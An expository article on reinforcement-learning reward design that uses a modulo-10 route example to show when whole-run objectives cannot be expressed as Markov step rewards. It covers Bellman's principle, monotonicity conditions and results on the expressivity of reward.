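# Reward design for objectives that do not decompose over subgoals

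## Step rewards, whole-run objectives and the modulo-10 route problem

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulator, a board game or a physical machine. At each step it observes the environment's state, such as the position of a robot or of the pieces on a board, and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, and most of the field's algorithms are designed to maximize that sum.

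A designer has to express what they want from the agent as rewards for single steps, which are added together. The belief that this is always possible is called the reward hypothesis. This approach works for many tasks. For example, a robot that loses a point every second and gains a hundred at the door will learn to hurry to the door. It is harder when the best way to finish a task depends on how the agent began it. The designer then has an objective, meaning a score or ranking over whole courses of behaviour, but no obvious way to divide it into rewards for single steps.

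### States, returns and values

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists its five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward that also depends on earlier steps is history-dependent, which much of the literature calls "non-Markovian".

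A run, also called a trajectory or episode, is one complete sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. This matters most for tasks that never end, where a plain sum could grow without limit. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the sum stays finite when γ is below 1. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. A short task with a definite end doesn't need discounting, and the example below doesn't use it.

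The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there onward under a given policy. Under the best policy it is the optimal value, V*, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\left\{\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s')\right]\right\}$$

In the Bellman equation, the value of state s is the highest expected sum, over all actions a, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state s′. Twenty junctions in a row with two roads out of each make 1,048,576 complete routes, but working backward from the end with the equation takes only twenty comparisons, one at each junction.

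That saving depends on an assumption that Richard Bellman stated in 1957 as the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones from the state it led to. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, summarise it as the claim that optimal plans consist of optimal sub-plans. Computer scientists call the same property optimal substructure. Road distances have this property. If the shortest road from Paris to Rome runs through Milan, the part from Milan to Rome must be the shortest road between those cities, because swapping in a shorter one would shorten the whole trip. This argument works only if improving a part also improves the whole.

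### The route problem

A traveller goes from S to M by a leg of length 4 or 7, then from M to G by a leg of length 5 or 1. The score is the total length modulo 10 (the remainder after division by 10), and the traveller wants to maximize it.

| Route | Total length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 7, then 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4, then 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 7, then 5 | 12 | 2 |

The obvious step reward for each leg is the leg's own size. Under that reward, the Bellman equation gives M a value of 5, the larger of 5 and 1. At S, the options are then worth 4 + 5 = 9 and 7 + 5 = 12, so the agent takes 7 and then 5. This route maximises the agent's return but is the worst of the four under the modulo-10 objective.

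The best continuation from M depends on the first leg. A traveller who arrives by the 4 should continue with the 5 (scoring 9 rather than 5), while one who arrives by the 7 should continue with the 1 (8 rather than 2). M therefore has no single value. The swap argument fails for the same reason, since replacing the 1 with the 5 raises the score by 4 after one first leg and lowers it by 6 after the other. The problem lacks monotonicity, the condition that improving the rest of a run never makes the whole run worse.

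Using rewards other than the leg sizes would not fix the problem, because no four numbers, one per leg, add up to the right scores. The two routes that begin with the 4 score 9 and 5, so the reward for the 5 would have to be 4 more than the reward for the 1. The two that begin with the 7 score 2 and 8, so the reward for the 5 would also have to be 6 less than the reward for the 1. A discount factor only rescales this difference, so the contradiction remains.

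Rosas and colleagues trace the Bellman equation to three conditions. The probabilities of what happens next must depend on the past only through some summary that the agent can update as it goes. The score must build up step by step from such a summary. The rule for averaging over chance must be compatible with both. The equation follows when all three conditions hold for the same state. On the traveller's map, the first and third hold because each leg has a fixed destination and nothing is random. The second fails because the score can't be built up from the locations S, M and G alone. Rosas and colleagues add that enlarging the state can often repair this kind of failure, and here it would be enough to add the running remainder, which is 4 or 7 on arrival at M.

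### Four grades of faithfulness

Some memoryless rewards may still be useful for the route, depending on how much of the objective they have to preserve. A reward is faithful if optimising it gives what the designer wants, and the designer's requirements can be modest or demanding.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, keep the task a designer has in mind apart from the reward that conveys it. They study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of runs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) goes through the same three forms. With a single best policy as the least demanding case and exact scores as the most demanding, a reward for ranking policies can be faithful in four grades:

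1. It keeps the best policy: whatever earns the highest return is also what the designer likes best.
2. It keeps the set of acceptable policies: every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. (Abel and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the acceptable policies all tie for the top.)
3. It keeps the full ranking of policies, down to the bad ones.
4. It keeps the exact scores: each policy's expected return equals its expected score.

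A policy that depends only on the traveller's location specifies one action at S and one at M, so the four routes match the four possible policies, and the reader can check each grade by hand.

A step reward can preserve the best policy by giving 1 for the 4, 1 for the 5 and 0 for the other two legs. The route 4 then 5 earns 2, more than any other route, so the agent takes that route and scores 9. But if roadworks close the 4, the agent has to take the 7. At M the 5 still earns the higher reward, so the agent scores 2 when it could have scored 8. Abel and colleagues prove a related general result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

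Now suppose the designer accepts any score of 8 or more. The acceptable routes are 4 then 5 and 7 then 1. Together they use each of the four legs once, as do the two unacceptable routes. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward whatever the step rewards are, so the acceptable routes cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, which they compare to the logical function XOR. It has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. A more natural example is a grid on which the agent should always move in the same direction, no matter which. No Markov reward ranks those four policies above all the others.

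The full ranking is out of reach too, since a reward that ordered the routes 9, 8, 5, 2 would also separate the acceptable from the unacceptable. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a similar four-policy ordering, which Markov rewards cannot produce and reward machines can. (A reward machine is a small automaton that reads events as they happen and pays the reward.)

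The agent is supposed to find the best policy, but the ranking of the others matters because trained agents often stop short of the optimum. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a standard toy world, a grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still at the start.

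A reward that ranks runs correctly can still rank policies incorrectly when chance is involved. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall the classical result from decision theory that utilities carry no meaning beyond the preferences they represent, so doubling them all or shifting them all by the same amount changes no choice. Other changes can alter choices even if they keep the runs in order. Suppose a designer uses a history-dependent reward that gives the four routes points by rank, from 4 for the best down to 1 for the worst. A certain score of 8 then earns 3 points, and a coin toss between 9 and 5 also earns 3 on average, although the true averages are 8 and 7. Rewarding exact scores avoids this error, and is possible if the state is enlarged. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement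 Learning*, prove that their construction, which stores a summary of past rewards, gives every policy, including poor ones, an expected return equal to its expected score.

### Faithful and learnable

Whether an agent can find the optimum is a separate matter. A reward is learnable if a practical algorithm can use it to reach the optimum with a feasible amount of data and time. Abel and colleagues credit Sorg with observing that reward both defines the task and supplies the "bread crumbs" that lead a learner to the optimum.

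A reward can have either property without the other. Rewarding each leg for its size is about as learnable as a reward can be, because the signal is immediate and consistent at every step, but it leads to the worst route. A reward that gives nothing until G and then gives the score is faithful in all four senses, because the return is the score, but it becomes harder to learn from as legs are added. With two legs, four trips cover every route. With twenty, there are about a million routes, and the single score at the end of each gives little hint of which leg to change, since changing a leg can move the remainder up or down depending on all the others.

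An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows both properties. They used the grid with the fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35, and chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. They trained two groups of agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. One group got a reward computed from the acceptable set, and the other got the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Averaged over 50 repetitions, agents with the computed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy, while those with the usual reward took longer and were still slightly off target at the end. The final difference reflects faithfulness, because the usual reward makes other policies optimal. The difference in speed reflects learnability, but it deserves less weight because the researchers expected it, given how much knowledge of the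 right answer they had built into the computed reward.

Learnability is also a large part of why designers keep using Markov rewards despite their limits. Abel and Ho point out that these rewards have historically been used more for computational convenience than for expressive power, since they fit dynamic programming, the backward calculation described above, and the many algorithms built on it. A reward that may depend on the entire past loses that convenience because the number of possible pasts grows rapidly with the length of the run.

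### Practical objectives with the same trouble

Few people need to maximise a remainder, but many ordinary objectives are also hard to break into steps. A network engineer may want the route whose narrowest link is as wide as possible, but maximising the sum of bandwidths would select links of 10 and 1 over two links of 4. A spacecraft should keep its top speed during descent low to avoid overheating, and top speed depends on the whole descent. An investor may want a high Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by its standard deviation, so the value of a gamble today depends on the gains so far. A delivery robot achieves nothing by reaching the office before it has collected the parcel. A robot that flips a switch each time it passes must pass an even number of times to leave the switch as it was, which is the route problem with 2 in place of 10.

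These cases are not equally bad. For the network engineer, if nothing is random, the widest continuation from any junction is always an optimal choice, whatever links came before. Rewarding each link by its bandwidth is wrong, but working backward still succeeds if one replaces the sum in the Bellman equation with a minimum. With randomness, the best continuation can depend on earlier rewards. In a two-step example from Nägele and colleagues, the score is the smaller of two rewards, and the first is 1 or −1 with equal probability before the agent acts. The agent should take one action after a 1 and the other after a −1.

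## Testing whether an objective decomposes

Neither the width of a route's narrowest link nor the remainder when its length is divided by a fixed number is a sum of step rewards. Working backward still solves the network engineer's problem, which depends on the narrowest link, but it can fail on the traveller's, which depends on the remainder. A designer can tell these two kinds of objective apart by scoring four runs.

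### The flip test

Pick a state that the agent can reach by two different beginnings, and two endings that are both available from there. Score all four combinations. If one ending is better after one beginning and worse after the other, the ranking has flipped. Writing J(h, e) for the score of a run that begins with h and ends with e, a flip means that

$$J(h,e)>J(h,e')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(h',e)<J(h',e')$$

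The traveller's map has a flip at M, where the 5 is the better ending after the 4 and the 1 is better after the 7. The delivery robot has a flip in the corridor outside the office, where it should go straight in if it is carrying the parcel and go back for the parcel otherwise. If the two endings are the best available, a single flip shows that optimal substructure fails on that state. The flip also suggests what the state leaves out, which is the running remainder for the traveller and whether the robot has the parcel.

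The size of the gap between the endings matters too. If, for every state and every pair of endings, J(h, e) − J(h, e′) is the same after every beginning, then the score is a sum of step rewards. The gap can also change size without reversing sign, which is a middle case between a constant gap and a flip. Suppose the traveller's score were the longest leg of the trip. After the 4, choosing the 5 would score 5 and choosing the 1 would score 4, while after the 7 either choice would score 7. The 5 is never the worse choice, but no sum of leg rewards reproduces these scores.

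Working backward is safe in the middle case, at least when nothing is random and there are finitely many endings. In this case, the ranking of two endings from the same state never reverses when the beginning changes, so one is at least as good as the other after every beginning. Each state therefore has an ending at least as good as all the others, whatever came before, and swapping it into any run through that state can't lower the score.

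A flip in the ranking of two endings does not always prevent the agent from reaching the optimum. It does no harm if a third ending beats both of them after every beginning, but it can matter if that third ending becomes unavailable.

A small example can show no flips even when the objective does not decompose. If the traveller's legs were 1 or 2 and then 3 or 4, no total would reach 10, so the remainder would behave like a sum and flips would appear only on longer trips. Sniedovich and Lew (2006), in *Dynamic Programming*, raise a related objection to a proposal for finding the right states by inspecting a problem's full decision tree. The modeller would first have to list every feasible solution, and the resulting states may reflect quirks of that one instance. After a few trial runs, it is therefore better to examine the rule that combines the steps.

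### Mitten's monotonicity condition

Bellman first stated the principle of optimality for a model in which flips can't happen. As Sniedovich and Lew describe it, the agent makes a series of decisions and receives a single reward at the end that depends only on the final state. Two beginnings that reach the same state at the same stage can lead to the same final states, and therefore to the same scores. In *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, Sniedovich (1986) argues that later writers misconstrued the principle because they overlooked these special features. On this reading, the route problem isn't a counterexample to Bellman. Every route ends at G but the scores differ, so the locations are the wrong states for his model. Bellman had warned that the modeller must sometimes construct the state variables artificially.

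Most objectives collect something along the way, and for those the combining rule matters. Mitten (1964), in *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes*, gave sufficient conditions for building an optimal process out of optimal subprocesses. The best known is monotonicity. Let g(s, a, y) be the score from state s onward when the agent takes action a and the rest of the run is worth y. The condition is that for every s and a,

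$$y\ge y'\;\Longrightarrow\; g(s,a,y)\ge g(s,a,y')$$

This states the swap argument for the road from Paris to Rome as a requirement on g. It rules out flips because a better ending stays at least as good as a worse one, whatever comes before them.

The condition fails for the problem of maximising x₁ times x₂, where each number lies between −2 and 1. Someone working backward picks the largest x₂, which is 1, and then the largest x₁, which is also 1, for a product of 1. The true maximum is 4, from −2 times −2. The better choice of x₂ depends on x₁, since setting x₂ to 1 rather than −2 gives a larger product when x₁ is 1 but a smaller one when x₁ is −2.

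A rule that reverses the order is still manageable if it does so predictably. Iwamoto (1977), in *The Second Principle of Optimality*, treats problems in which each stage either preserves the order of the later scores or reverses it, and shows that a backward calculation works if it maximises at some stages and minimises at others. One of his examples is to maximise

$$\frac{1+x}{x+\dfrac{1+y}{y+1+z}}$$

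where x, y and z are not negative and add up to at most c. The whole fraction grows as the inner one shrinks, so the later stage should minimise. For any x, it does this by setting y = 0 and giving z all that is left of c, which brings the inner fraction down to 1/(1 + z). The first stage maximises, and its best choice is x = 0. That leaves all of c for z, and the whole comes to 1 + c.

For the product of x₁ and x₂, multiplying by x₁ preserves the order of the x₂ values when x₁ is positive and reverses it when x₁ is negative, so it is enough to carry the largest and smallest possible x₂ backward. These are 1 and −2, and choosing x₁ = −2 then gives 4. This method doesn't work for remainders, because adding 7 modulo 10 neither preserves the order nor reverses it. It keeps 1 below 2, since they become 8 and 9, but moves 5 below 1, since they become 2 and 8.

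All of this uses only comparisons, so the scores don't have to be numbers, and a designer who can only say which of two runs is better can still use the flip test. Mitten later replaced numerical rewards with a preference order over outcomes, for problems of finite length. Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* extends that approach to problems of infinite length and shows that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy (one that always treats the same state the same way) is optimal.

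### Strict and weak monotonicity

Mitten's condition allows ties, which matter when the score is a maximum or minimum. If the score is the longest leg, for example, both routes that begin with the 7 score 7, so 7 then 1 is an optimal route even though the 1 is the worse way to leave M. Under a weakly monotone rule, choosing the best endings always produces a best run, but a best run can also contain an ending that is not the best. Strict monotonicity rules this out, because a better ending then always makes the whole run better. Iwamoto proves that if every stage is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, each later part of an optimal policy is optimal for its own subproblem.

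An agent that only has to find one good run can ignore the difference between weak and strict order preservation, but it matters when separate decision-makers each hold a piece of the plan. Sobrinho (2002) studied computer networks in which each router chooses only the next hop. His isotonicity property requires that two paths keep their order when both are extended by the same path, at the front or at the back. He proves that this is necessary and sufficient for a generalised version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find optimal paths. But without the strict version, in which the better path must stay strictly better, packets may loop. Suppose routers A and B each have a link of width 5 to the destination and a link of width 10 to each other. A path is as wide as its narrowest link, so going through the neighbour is as good as going direct. If A then forwards to B and B forwards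 to A, the packets never reach the destination.

Even when the objective is an ordinary discounted sum, an optimal policy can take a foolish action in a state that it reaches with probability zero. Porteus (1975) gives an example in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*. The action doesn't lower the expected return, so the policy remains optimal. A designer who finds a strange action in a policy should therefore check whether the agent ever reaches that state before concluding that the objective doesn't decompose.

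### Conditions for a Bellman equation

Mitten's condition concerns how scores combine. When the environment involves chance, a designer also has to consider how the probabilities evolve and how to average over them. Rosas and colleagues write the general problem as choosing a policy π to maximise F[J(H)], where H is a random run under π, J scores a run, and F turns the distribution of scores into one number, usually the expected value. They then put a condition on each part of this problem.

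- **Dynamics.** Some summary of the past, together with the next action, fixes the probabilities of the next state. The agent must be able to update the summary from step to step.
- **Return.** Another updatable summary fixes a local score ℓ for each step, and the score of the run is ℓ₀ ⊕ ℓ₁ ⊕ ℓ₂ and so on. The operation ⊕ can be anything associative, meaning that the placing of brackets makes no difference.
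- **Aggregation.** Averaging in stages must give the same result as averaging all at once. There must also be an operation ⊙ such that, for any score u already certain and any uncertain remainder Y,

$$\mathbf{F}[\,u\oplus Y\,]=u\odot\mathbf{F}[\,Y\,]$$

The equation means that F[Y] is all one needs to know about the future. For expected sums it becomes E[u + Y] = u + E[Y], which is always true.

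With ordinary probabilities, the dynamics condition can always be met by using the whole history as the summary, as Rosas and colleagues point out. The important questions are therefore whether a small summary is enough and whether the same summary works for both the dynamics and the return. On their strict reading, even ordinary discounting needs a little memory, because the score of a step at time t is γᵗ times the reward and the summary has to keep track of γᵗ.

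Let z be the two summaries taken together. Theorem 1 states that if all three conditions hold, the value of any policy that acts on z satisfies

$$V_\pi(z)=\mathbf{F}\left[\,\ell(z,a,s')\odot V_\pi(z')\,\right]$$

where F averages over the policy's action a and the next state s′, and z′ is the updated summary. This is a recursion for evaluating a policy that someone has already chosen. Finding the best policy takes more. Theorem 2 adds the assumptions that F and ⊙ are monotonic and that some policy attains the optimal value, and concludes that

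$$V^{*}(z)=\sup_{\mu}\,\mathbf{F}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\,\ell(z,a,s')\odot V^{*}(z')\,\right]$$

where μ ranges over the possible rules for picking the action, including random ones.

Only one direction of the proof uses monotonicity. The optimal value is at least as large as the right-hand side because an agent can always take an action and then follow the best continuation. The other direction is that no policy does better. Any policy's continuation is worth at most V*, and by Mitten's monotonicity condition, the policy's whole value is then at most what V* would give. Without that condition, a backward calculation still returns a score that some policy achieves, but it may miss a better policy.

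Rosas and colleagues state the condition on ⊙ with strict inequalities, which would exclude maximum and minimum. Their proof uses only weak inequalities, so Theorem 2 holds for both when nothing is random.

### Why remainders fail

If step scores have to be combined by ordinary addition, the route problem does not meet the return condition with the map's locations as states, because no four leg rewards add up to the right totals. But the condition allows any associative operation, including addition modulo 10 (⊕). For example, (7 ⊕ 5) ⊕ 9 = 2 ⊕ 9 = 1, and 7 ⊕ (5 ⊕ 9) = 7 ⊕ 4 = 1. With the leg lengths as local scores, the return decomposes under ⊕ without any memory.

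Theorem 1 then applies to the map as it stands, since its roads involve no chance. A policy that takes the 7 and then the 5 has value 5 at M and 7 ⊕ 5 = 2 at S, which is correct. But monotonicity fails, because 5 is more than 1 while 7 ⊕ 5 = 2 is less than 7 ⊕ 1 = 8. The Bellman equation can therefore evaluate each of the four policies correctly and still be unreliable for choosing among them.

The backward calculation can also find the optimum by luck. With addition modulo 10, it gives M a value of 5 and S the larger of 4 ⊕ 5 = 9 and 7 ⊕ 5 = 2. It returns 9, the true optimum, because the best route happens to use the ending that scores highest from M alone. If the 4 is changed to a 6, the calculation compares 6 ⊕ 5 = 1 with 7 ⊕ 5 = 2 and returns 2, although 7 then 1 would have scored 8. A designer who tried only the original legs might well conclude that swapping the operator had solved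 the problem.

Some systems tolerate this kind of failure. In *Routing in Equilibrium*, Sobrinho and Griffin (2010) consider path problems in which choosing the best path and then extending it gives a different result from extending all the paths and then choosing. They suggest that a locally optimal path, one in a stable equilibrium, may sometimes be good enough, and note that routing between internet providers evolved in this way. In the altered route problem, M would settle on the 5 and S on the 7, and neither could do better by switching, given what the other offers. The traveller would still score 2. To get the 8, a designer has to include the remainder in the state, so that the two beginnings lead to different states.

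### Averages over chance

Remainders have a second problem when the legs are random. Suppose one ending from M always has length 4 and another has length 0 or 8 with equal probability, so both have a mean of 4. After a leg of 3, the first ending scores 7, while the second scores 3 or 1, for a mean of 2. No operation ⊙ can map the inputs 3 and 4 to both 7 and 2, so the aggregation condition fails. Theorem 1 therefore no longer applies, and the recursion may give wrong values even for a fixed policy.

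The maximum also fails the flip test on the same two endings if the certain length is raised from 4 to 4.5. After a 0, the certain ending ranks higher, with a maximum of 4.5 against a mean of 4 for the random ending. After a 5, the random ending ranks higher, because it gives a maximum of 5 or 8, for a mean of 6.5, while the certain ending gives 5. If the environment is random, the test should therefore include random endings, since an objective can pass when all the endings are fixed and still fail when some are random.

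This is easy to miss because a recursion can converge even when it computes the wrong thing. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) replace the usual r + γv with other functions of the reward and the next value, and prove that many of the resulting equations still converge. They also stress that the equation then defines what the values mean. For example, "power discounting" replaces γv with (1 + v)^γ − 1 for positive v. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent must choose between a certain move to a state worth 1 and a 1% chance of reaching a state worth 200. Under ordinary discounting, these options are worth 0.5 and 1, so the agent takes the gamble. Under power discounting, they are worth about 0.41 and 0.13, so it takes the certain move. A designer who wanted the agent to maximise expected totals would unintentionally get a cautious one.

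Other ways of aggregating can meet the condition where the plain average doesn't, and some risk measures fail it even for sums.

### Six common rules

Whether the mean of a run's rewards decomposes depends on whether runs vary in length. If every run has the same number of steps, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it ranks runs the same way the sum does. If lengths vary, which ending is better can depend on the rewards before it. For example, one ending might be a single step worth 6 and another three steps worth 5 each. After a single step worth 10, the short ending gives the higher mean, 8 against 6.25. After a single step worth 0, the long ending does, 3.75 against 3.

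The table applies the test to fixed runs and then to expected scores, using the certain 4 and the even chance of 0 or 8 as the two endings.

| Rule | Fixed runs | Expected score: certain 4 against 0 or 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Passes, strictly | Passes: after a 3, both are worth 7 |
| Maximum | Passes, weakly: after a 7, a 5 and a 1 tie | Fails: after a 5, they are worth 5 and 6.5 |
| Minimum | Passes, weakly: after a 1, a 5 and a 4 tie | Fails: after a 5, they are worth 4 and 2.5 |
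| Product | Passes strictly if all factors are positive, weakly if some can be zero; fails if some can be negative | Averages correctly: after a 3, both are worth 12; negative factors still cause flips |
| Mean | Passes strictly if all runs have the same length; can fail otherwise | Passes for runs of two steps: after a 3, both are worth 3.5 |
| Remainder modulo 10 | Fails: the 5 beats the 1 after a 4 and loses after a 7 | Fails: after a 3, they are worth 7 and 2 |

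## What a reward without memory can express

Because of the flip at M, no Markov reward can make both of the traveller's good routes, 4-5 and 7-1, earn more than both bad ones, 4-1 and 7-5. Suppose a designer pays a for the 4, b for the 7, c for the 5 and d for the 1. Comparing the two routes that begin with the 4, and then the two that begin with the 7, gives

$$a+c>a+d\;\Rightarrow\;c>d\qquad\text{and}\qquad b+d>b+c\;\Rightarrow\;d>c$$

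No numbers satisfy both conditions.

Rewarding only the legs of one chosen route does make that route the best, and the same method works for many problems besides the traveller's. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, note that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action, so the policy earns the maximum at every step.

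Most requirements lie between these two. There are 15 sets of routes that a designer might call acceptable, and a Markov reward can place 13 of them above the remaining routes. The two exceptions are the pairs of routes with no leg in common. A Markov reward can produce only 8 of the 24 possible full rankings without ties, because the best route must use the leg with the higher reward at each stage and the worst route must use the other two legs. It can't produce the ranking given by the modulo-10 score, where the best route (4-5) and the worst (7-5) share the 5.

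### Finding a reward or proving there is none

Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of runs. They prove that for each kind, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can match. They prove all three cases with an XOR example that has the same structure as the traveller's four legs. No Markov reward can match it, whatever the discount factor or transition probabilities.

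Their proofs also give a quick check that needs no arithmetic. An agent can turn any policy into the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If a reward separates the acceptable policies from the rest, every policy along the way from an acceptable one to the best must also be acceptable, so the acceptable policies must be connected by single changes. Routes 4-5 and 7-1 are not, because changing one leg of either gives a bad route. The same check rules out "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies differ in every cell.

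Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a reward exists. Suppose there are three junctions in a row, each with a left and a right road, and every route is acceptable except left-left-left and right-right-right. The six acceptable routes are connected, but no reward can make all of them earn more than both unacceptable ones. Any route and its mirror image together use every road once, so every such pair has the same total reward, including the pair of unacceptable routes.

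For a definite answer, Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The algorithm first computes ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards:

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality. The program looks for the rewards that satisfy all these inequalities with the largest margin ε. For the traveller's two good routes, the inequalities are a + c ≥ a + d + ε and b + d ≥ b + c + ε. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin can't be positive and the algorithm reports that no reward exists. If 4-5 is the only acceptable route and rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the program finds a margin of 1, with a = c = 1 and b = d = 0.

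The argument about single changes shows that the designer only needs to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, meaning those that differ from an acceptable policy in only one state. Comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would take too long, since even 20 states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion policies. With only the neighbours to check, the running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the list that describes the task. But the designer needs to know the environment's transition probabilities and must be free to use any numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm solves every case.

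They also measured how often random tasks have a reward. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on each. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting some sets had no reward. The share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different, as expected from the argument about single changes. It was also lower when the acceptable policies had to tie for the top. On the traveller's map, this stricter requirement reduces the number of sets with a reward from 13 to 9, because three routes can't tie unless the fourth ties with them. The problem therefore isn't confined to contrived examples, but people don't choose tasks at random, so the percentages are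 weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into it.

### Five conditions on preferences

Abel and colleagues start from a particular environment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* instead asks what a designer's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them in any environment. The hypothesis in its title comes from Richard Sutton, who proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including random mixtures of histories. The first four of its five conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

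- **Completeness.** The designer can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

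If preferences meet these four conditions, every history has a utility, and the designer prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The conditions are enough for a history-dependent reward, because the reward at each step can be the change in utility. If the utility of an unfinished trip is its running remainder, the reward for the 5 is +5 after the 4 (from 4 to 9) and −5 after the 7 (from 7 to 2).

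A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence on the past. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any histories A and B,

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\left[u(A)-u(B)\right]$$

where t·A is the history A with step t in front of it and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the gap between them, but may not widen or reverse it.

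In the undiscounted case, where γ(t) = 1, the condition is that if a coin toss will decide between two histories, and one of them has to begin with an extra step, the designer must not care which one. Suppose the histories are the 5 alone and the 1 alone, and the extra step is the 4. Putting the 4 before the 5 gives outcomes that score 9 and 1, and putting it before the 1 gives 5 and 5. Both average 5, so the condition holds. With the 7 as the extra step, the averages are 1.5 and 6.5, so the designer does care. No discount factor can fix this, because γ(7) would have to be −6/4 = −1.5.

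The central theorem states that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are rewards r(t) and discount factors γ(t) such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history h. One direction follows almost directly from the fifth condition. Rearranging it shows that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) is the same number whatever h is, and that number serves as the reward for t. The discount factor may differ from step to step. A single fixed discount requires a stricter condition, which Ávila Pires and colleagues state in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025).

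*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that if discount factors above 1 are also allowed, the fifth condition is equivalent, given the other four, to memorylessness, meaning that putting the same step in front of two options never changes which is better. This is the flip test applied to random endings as well as fixed ones. The longest-leg score never flips on fixed runs but does when one of the endings is random, so no Markov reward can represent it.

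"Settling" the hypothesis here means finding the exact conditions under which it holds. The theorem doesn't show that people's goals meet those conditions. A goal that violates one of them can still have a reward that expresses it in a particular environment, because the conditions cover every conceivable history, including many that may never occur there. If roadworks closed the 7, leg lengths would be a faithful reward, although the modulo-10 objective would still violate the fifth condition.

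### Several goals, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three practical classes of objective. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly.

When an objective combines several rewards, if any single Markov reward ranks policies correctly, then some weighted sum of the original rewards provably does too, so the designer only has to check weighted sums. Suppose a taxi company gives each driving policy one score for punctuality and one for comfort, and judges the policy by the lower of its two expected scores. One policy scores (10, 0), another (0, 10), a third (4, 4), and staying parked scores (0, 0). The company ranks the third policy first. For a sum with weights w₁ and w₂ to do the same, the third policy must beat staying parked, which requires w₁ + w₂ > 0. It must also beat the other two, so 4(w₁ + w₂) must be more than both 10w₁ and 10w₂. Adding these two inequalities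 gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible when w₁ + w₂ is positive. Therefore no single Markov reward can express the company's ranking.

Adding memory to the reward wouldn't help the taxi company, because its preferences violate the independence axiom. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the first two policies gives expected scores of (5, 5), which the company's rule ranks above either policy alone. But under any reward, including a history-dependent one, the coin toss's expected return is the average of the two policies' returns, which can't be higher than both.

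A limit on an average has the same effect. Suppose a courier firm wants as much pay as possible with at most one expected fine a day. It prefers a plan with pay 5 and one fine to a plan with pay 10 and two fines, because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the courier at home half the time under either plan. The first plan then averages 2.5 in pay and half a fine, and the second averages 5 in pay and one fine. Both meet the limit, so the firm now prefers the second. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar reversal to show that constrained objectives can violate independence.

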